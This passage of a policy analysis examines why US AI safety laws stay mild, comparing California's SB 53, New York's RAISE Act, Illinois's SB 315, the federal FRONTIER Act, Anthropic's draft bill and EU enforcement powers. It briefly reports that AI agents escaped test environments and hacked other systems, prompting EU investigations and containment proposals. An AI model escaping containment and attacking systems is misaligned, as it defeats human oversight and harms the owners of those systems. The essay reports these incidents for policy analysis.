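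Visible harm explains more of the pattern. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he could imagine self-driving trucks on the interstate day and night, and that his main concern about AI was the loss of jobs, including his own. Jain reports that voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries, but did not oppose one in software engineering and manufacturing, which are already the most exposed to AI. Voters seem to want action where they can see the harm, which would account for the ballot measures, the campaign in Texas and the low ranking of AI as a whole.

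Motivated disbelief has the weakest support. Under this explanation, fear should push people in both parties towards thinking AI is safe, but 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said it was developing too fast, and 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans wanted stricter government regulation. The gap between the parties could come from Trump's influence or from Republicans' general dislike of regulation.

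A weaker form of denial would fit the polls better. People may admit that AI could kill everyone but avoid thinking about it, which protects their peace of mind about as well as disbelief would. Denter's model doesn't allow for this, because its voters can get relief only by changing their beliefs. To a candidate, this avoidance would look exactly like low salience. Researchers could tell the two apart by describing a credible way to prevent the harm and then asking people to rank the issues again. AI should move up the list for people who had been avoiding a hopeless subject, but not for people who simply care more about prices.

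In the meantime, candidates have little to gain from promising strict AI rules. If 1% of voters decide on AI alone and four in five of them want stricter rules, the only candidate who offers such rules gains a 0.6-point lead. An industry-funded advertising campaign could easily reduce that candidate's margin by more. Jain compares the situation to abortion before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*. Polls had shown that ending *Roe* was unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans once it happened. Jain's colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that only a crisis will make AI matter as much to voters.

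## AI laws passed and proposed in 2025 and 2026

If AI policy is in a mild-policy equilibrium, we would expect elected politicians to pass laws suited to a small danger, and not to make them much stricter after frightening news. Three US states have passed fairly mild safety laws for developers of frontier models, the most capable AI systems. But a bipartisan bill in Congress would let the government stop a dangerous model.

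### How to tell a mild law from a strict one

A law's strictness is better judged by how it would apply to one difficult case than by how many duties it contains. In this case, a company has published a safety plan, followed it and told the truth about it, and now wants to release a model that most outside experts consider dangerous.

| Type of law | What happens in this case |
|---|---|
| Disclosure | People can read the plan, and the authorities hear about serious incidents afterwards |
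| Compliance audit | An auditor confirms that the company followed its plan |
| Adequacy audit | An assessor reports that the plan is not good enough |
| Power to stop a model | An official or a court can suspend the model if the government makes its case |
| Licensing | The company can't release the model until a regulator approves it |

Only the last two types of law can prevent the release, and they differ most when the evidence is ambiguous. Suppose the side with the burden of proof must show an 80% probability that it is right. If the model has a 25% chance of being dangerous, the government can't suspend it under the fourth type of law. Under the fifth, the company can't get a licence, because it can show only a 75% chance that the model is safe.

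### Three state laws

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047 (Goodwin, 2025). New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 followed. The main duties in SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
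| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; safety plans and audits from January 2028 |
| Duties | Publish a safety plan and reports on new models, report critical incidents, protect whistleblowers | Close to California's | Similar, plus a yearly independent audit |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
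| Type of law | Disclosure | Disclosure | Compliance audit |

A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company these duties cover. The Illinois audit also checks only compliance, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins, so the company would pass in the awkward case.

New York's legislature first passed a tougher version of the RAISE Act than the one that became law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the first version had fines of $10 million, rising to $30 million for later violations, and that the final version cut them by 90%. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments replaced much of the bill with text from California's AI law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Hochul's stated reason for the changes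 was that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes them to pressure from the technology industry.

Some Republicans voted for these laws. FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) records a 13–0 committee vote for SB 53 that included three Republican senators, Brian Jones, Rosilicie Ochoa Bogh and Suzette Valladares. The final Senate vote was closer, at 29–8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and both of the bill's sponsors were Democrats. In Illinois, the website anintent, citing NBC News, gives votes of 52–5 in the Senate and 110–0 in the House.

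The Illinois legislature passed the strictest of the three laws with almost no opposition. If legislators had thought voters would punish them for regulating AI, at least a few House members would probably have voted no.

### The main federal bill

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) in July 2026. BillTrack50 lists three sponsors from each party. The bill combines four of the five types of law in the test.

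Every frontier developer would have to publish a report on each new model it releases and tell the Commerce Department about critical incidents within 72 hours. Companies with revenue above $50 million that had spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years would also have to publish a safety plan and pay for a yearly audit of whether they followed it. The largest, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would have to hire an assessor licensed by the Commerce Department. The assessor would report at least every six months on whether the company's safeguards were adequate.

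The bill defines safeguards as adequate if they make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. If a model would bring benefits worth $100 billion and could cause a $5 trillion catastrophe, its safeguards would have to keep the probability of that catastrophe below 2%. Voters in Denter's model make much the same comparison when they weigh the cost of a needlessly strict policy against the harm it might prevent. Under the bill, an expert would make the comparison and would have no votes to gain from a comfortable answer.

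The bill does not directly fine a company for failing this assessment. The company must say what it will do about the assessor's recommendations, and the assessor then says whether that is enough. Later regulations could require some corrections.

The Commerce secretary could stop a model only after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", where a catastrophe is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days, during which a court could hear only constitutional objections. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it. Violating an order would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and deliberate violators could face ten years in prison.

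The bill's requirement that a risk be "imminent" may be easier to meet than it sounds. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of the harm. Under a literal reading, the secretary could act on a serious risk that exists today even if the harm might be years away, though a court might read the word more narrowly. Either way, the secretary could stop a model, but the bill falls short of licensing because a company could release one without asking for permission.

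The bill was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. Saxena (2026) reported in mid-September, in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that the House had not yet voted on any of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee.

### Anthropic's draft

In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. An Anthropic spokesperson called its contents "sensible policies", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Safety advocates thought the bill was too weak. The table relies on accounts of the draft in Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) and Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026).

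| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors | Need a licence and must be independent of the industry | Register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves |
| Who can stop a model | The Commerce secretary | A federal court, if the department asks |
| What the court does | Overturns a final order only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful | Decides every question without deferring to the department |
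| Safety standards | The department sets minimum requirements and reviews them yearly | The department can't set them |
| States suspending a model over catastrophic risk | No express ban | Banned |

Both texts use the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, so they differ mainly in how hard they would make it to act. Hashim argues that the draft could make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is under existing law. The FRONTIER Act would also limit action, because its emergency orders would be the only way for a federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.

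A reasonable argument for involving a court first is that an official who can suspend a product overnight can also use that power against a company the president dislikes. But the draft requires the court to weigh the harm of blocking a model and, as Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out, doesn't say that it must also weigh the harm of not blocking it. It should require both. Hashim says the draft has better rules than the FRONTIER Act on company security and failures of containment. Anthropic said it would rewrite the part about state laws, which was "not precise enough".

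### Attempts to override state laws

A federal law can override state laws, which lawyers call preemption. Republicans in Congress were trying to block the enforcement of state AI laws in November 2025, as Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes what came next:

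- On December 11, 2025, President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money.
- On March 20, 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
- On July 1, the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal rules already override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act.

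None of these was a statute, and the privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission can cancel state laws. Colorado nonetheless replaced its law with a weaker one in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. Other states still went ahead with AI laws. Hochul signed the RAISE Act a week after Trump signed the order, and Illinois passed SB 315 the following spring.

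In Congress, preemption has opponents in both parties. The draft bill that Obernolte and Trahan circulated in June would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed that draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *US Federal*. The conservative Republican Chip Roy called preemption a "non-starter", the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports. The July version would stop states from imposing new disclosure, audit or incident-reporting duties on developers. On November 19, Trahan proposed changing it to allow stricter state laws.

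This matters for Denter's argument because his model has only one electorate. Suppose the typical American voter initially gives severe harm a probability of 20%, and the typical Californian gives it 30%. With the earlier numbers, national candidates always offer the mild policy, while California's candidates offer the strict one when the danger is severe. A developer that wants to sell in California would then have to follow the strict rules there, and might follow them everywhere to avoid making two versions of its AI model.

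Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states with frontier AI laws make up about 40% of the US AI market, according to Dougherty (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says that the three laws have created a national standard in practice. A few worried states could therefore protect the whole country from the mild-policy equilibrium unless Congress overrode their laws, although the standard they have set so far is mild.

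### Letting officials decide

The European Commission, whose officials do not stand for election, can already enforce AI rules. The Next Web reported that since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $20 billion in revenue could owe $600 million, compared with $1 million for a violation of SB 53.

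The Commission also seems to be responding to bad news. Reuters, citing a Bloomberg report of December 4, wrote that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. An investigation may not lead to a penalty, and some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers such testing.

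The contrast with the United States is suggestive, but it may have other causes. European voters did not stop elected politicians from writing these powers into the EU's law. The companies under scrutiny are also American, so Europe has fewer jobs and less tax revenue to lose by restricting them.

Giving officials this kind of power could avoid the failure in Denter's model. His candidates have to promise one policy whatever the truth. Suppose a candidate could instead promise that an official would impose the strict policy only if the danger proved severe. With Δ = 2 and β = 3, a voter who has ignored bad news and still gives severe harm a probability of 20% expects to lose:

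- 1.2 under the strict policy
- 1.0 under the mild policy
- 0.4 if an official who is always right decides

This voter would support the third option without accepting the bad news. The voter gains from delegation as long as the official is at least 1.33 times as likely to impose the strict policy when the danger is severe as when it is mild. In the severe state, about 69% of voters are in this position, so the candidate who offers to delegate would win. The other 31% have taken good news as proof of safety and see only the risk that the official will impose the strict policy needlessly. In the mild state the proportions are reversed, and the mild policy would win.

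The calculation isn't in Denter's paper, and it assumes the official doesn't just do what frightened voters want. The Commerce secretary works for the president, and the current president has called concern about AI a hoax. Voters who expect the secretary never to use the power would see no difference between the FRONTIER Act and the mild policy. A European commissioner answers less directly to voters, but isn't fully independent of elected governments.

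### Other explanations for mild laws

A mild law could be the result of voters' denial, but at least five other explanations are plausible. Each makes somewhat different predictions.

| Explanation | Timing | Party differences | Response to bad news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters' denial | Laws stay mild | Both parties offer mild laws | None |
| The danger really is small | Laws stay mild | Small among informed politicians | Small, because the news means little |
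| Lobbying | Bills weaken late, in private negotiations | Depend on whom the industry can influence | Companies propose milder bills of their own |
| Low salience | A few interested legislators set the pace | Small, with lopsided votes | Brief attention, then delay |
| Fear of losing a technological race | Rules loosen as rivals catch up | Politicians split over the importance of the race | Weaker than the response to foreign progress |
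| Uncertainty about what works | Disclosure first, stronger rules later | Small | New rules aimed at the specific failure |

Two of these can lead even worried Bayesian voters to prefer a mild law. If a needless strict policy would also lose the country its lead over a rival, the loss from that policy might double. Because β is measured relative to that loss, it would fall from 3 to 1.5, and the belief needed to justify the strict policy would rise from 25% to 40%. A voter who thinks severe harm is 30% likely would then switch to the mild law, even though their estimate of the danger hasn't changed.

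Uncertainty can have the same effect. Suppose there are two periods, and a disclosure law in the first will reveal whether the danger is severe. A strict law would reveal nothing, because companies would not release the models. Leaving out the unavoidable loss, the voter at 30% expects to lose 0.9 by starting with disclosure and then choosing correctly, compared with 1.4 from strict rules in both periods. But if the harm in the first period is permanent and continues into the second, the expected loss from starting with disclosure rises to 1.8, and strict rules are better. Waiting to learn is therefore a good reason for mild laws when the risk is fraud or faulty chatbots, but a poor one when the risk is a disaster from which nobody could recover.

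The sequence of laws is more consistent with uncertainty about severe harm than with denial of it. Within ten months, legislators moved from disclosure requirements in California to audit requirements in Illinois, and then to a federal proposal for licensed assessors and emergency orders. They may have built on what earlier laws had made acceptable. Newsom described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

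The RAISE Act went in the other direction, and lobbying explains that better than voters' beliefs do. New York's legislators had already passed the stricter version in June 2025, so they evidently did not expect to lose their seats over it. The cuts came afterwards, in negotiations with the governor. California's legislature had also passed a stricter bill than its governor would accept. Denial among voters should have discouraged both legislatures from passing the stricter bills, even though governors face elections too and legislators sometimes pass popular bills expecting a veto.

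The lopsided votes in Illinois are about equally consistent with low salience, uncertainty and denial, since all three predict that the parties will largely agree. Party positions are more mixed at the federal level. A Republican president has tried to override state laws, mostly from Democratic states, while a Republican and a Democrat lead the strictest major bill. Fear of losing the AI race to China explains some of this, because the White House emphasises that competition more than most state legislators do. Roy's opposition shows that some Republicans care more about the power of the states.

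The response to bad news would be the best test of denial, but the timing of the laws makes that test hard to apply. New York had finished amending its law by March 2026, and the Illinois legislature passed SB 315 in May, both before the summer's incidents. According to Hashim, even the FRONTIER Act dates from a time when AI safety was a much less prominent political issue. IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, suggests that the June draft was partly a response to Illinois. In a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Scott Peters, one of the bill's sponsors, argued for uniform standards in place of a "fifty-state patch" of laws. Congress may therefore have moved towards stricter rules partly because companies wanted a single set of them.

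Some politicians asked for more regulation after the incidents. In August, Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that, after the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models. Uncertainty predicts this kind of specific response, whereas in Denter's basic model no candidate would have a reason to make it. But making a proposal takes little effort, and Congress had passed no frontier safety law by early December. Low salience predicts this combination of new proposals and no votes. Anthropic's October draft fits the prediction about lobbying, although the company had been promoting similar policies since June.

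The danger could still be small and mild laws correct. Legislators' behavior can't show whether this is so, because they don't know how large the danger is either. The evidence for denial is weaker than the evidence for lobbying in New York or low salience in Congress, but denial could be one reason salience is low.

The next Congress should provide a better test, because its members will start work after a year of incidents and an election. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, reports that members want heavier regulation but may face a presidential veto. If Congress passes a bill creating a power to stop dangerous models and Trump vetoes it, federal law will stay mild even though a majority of legislators voted for something stricter. The mild-policy equilibrium would explain that outcome poorly,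 because in Denter's model nobody who needs votes offers the strict policy.
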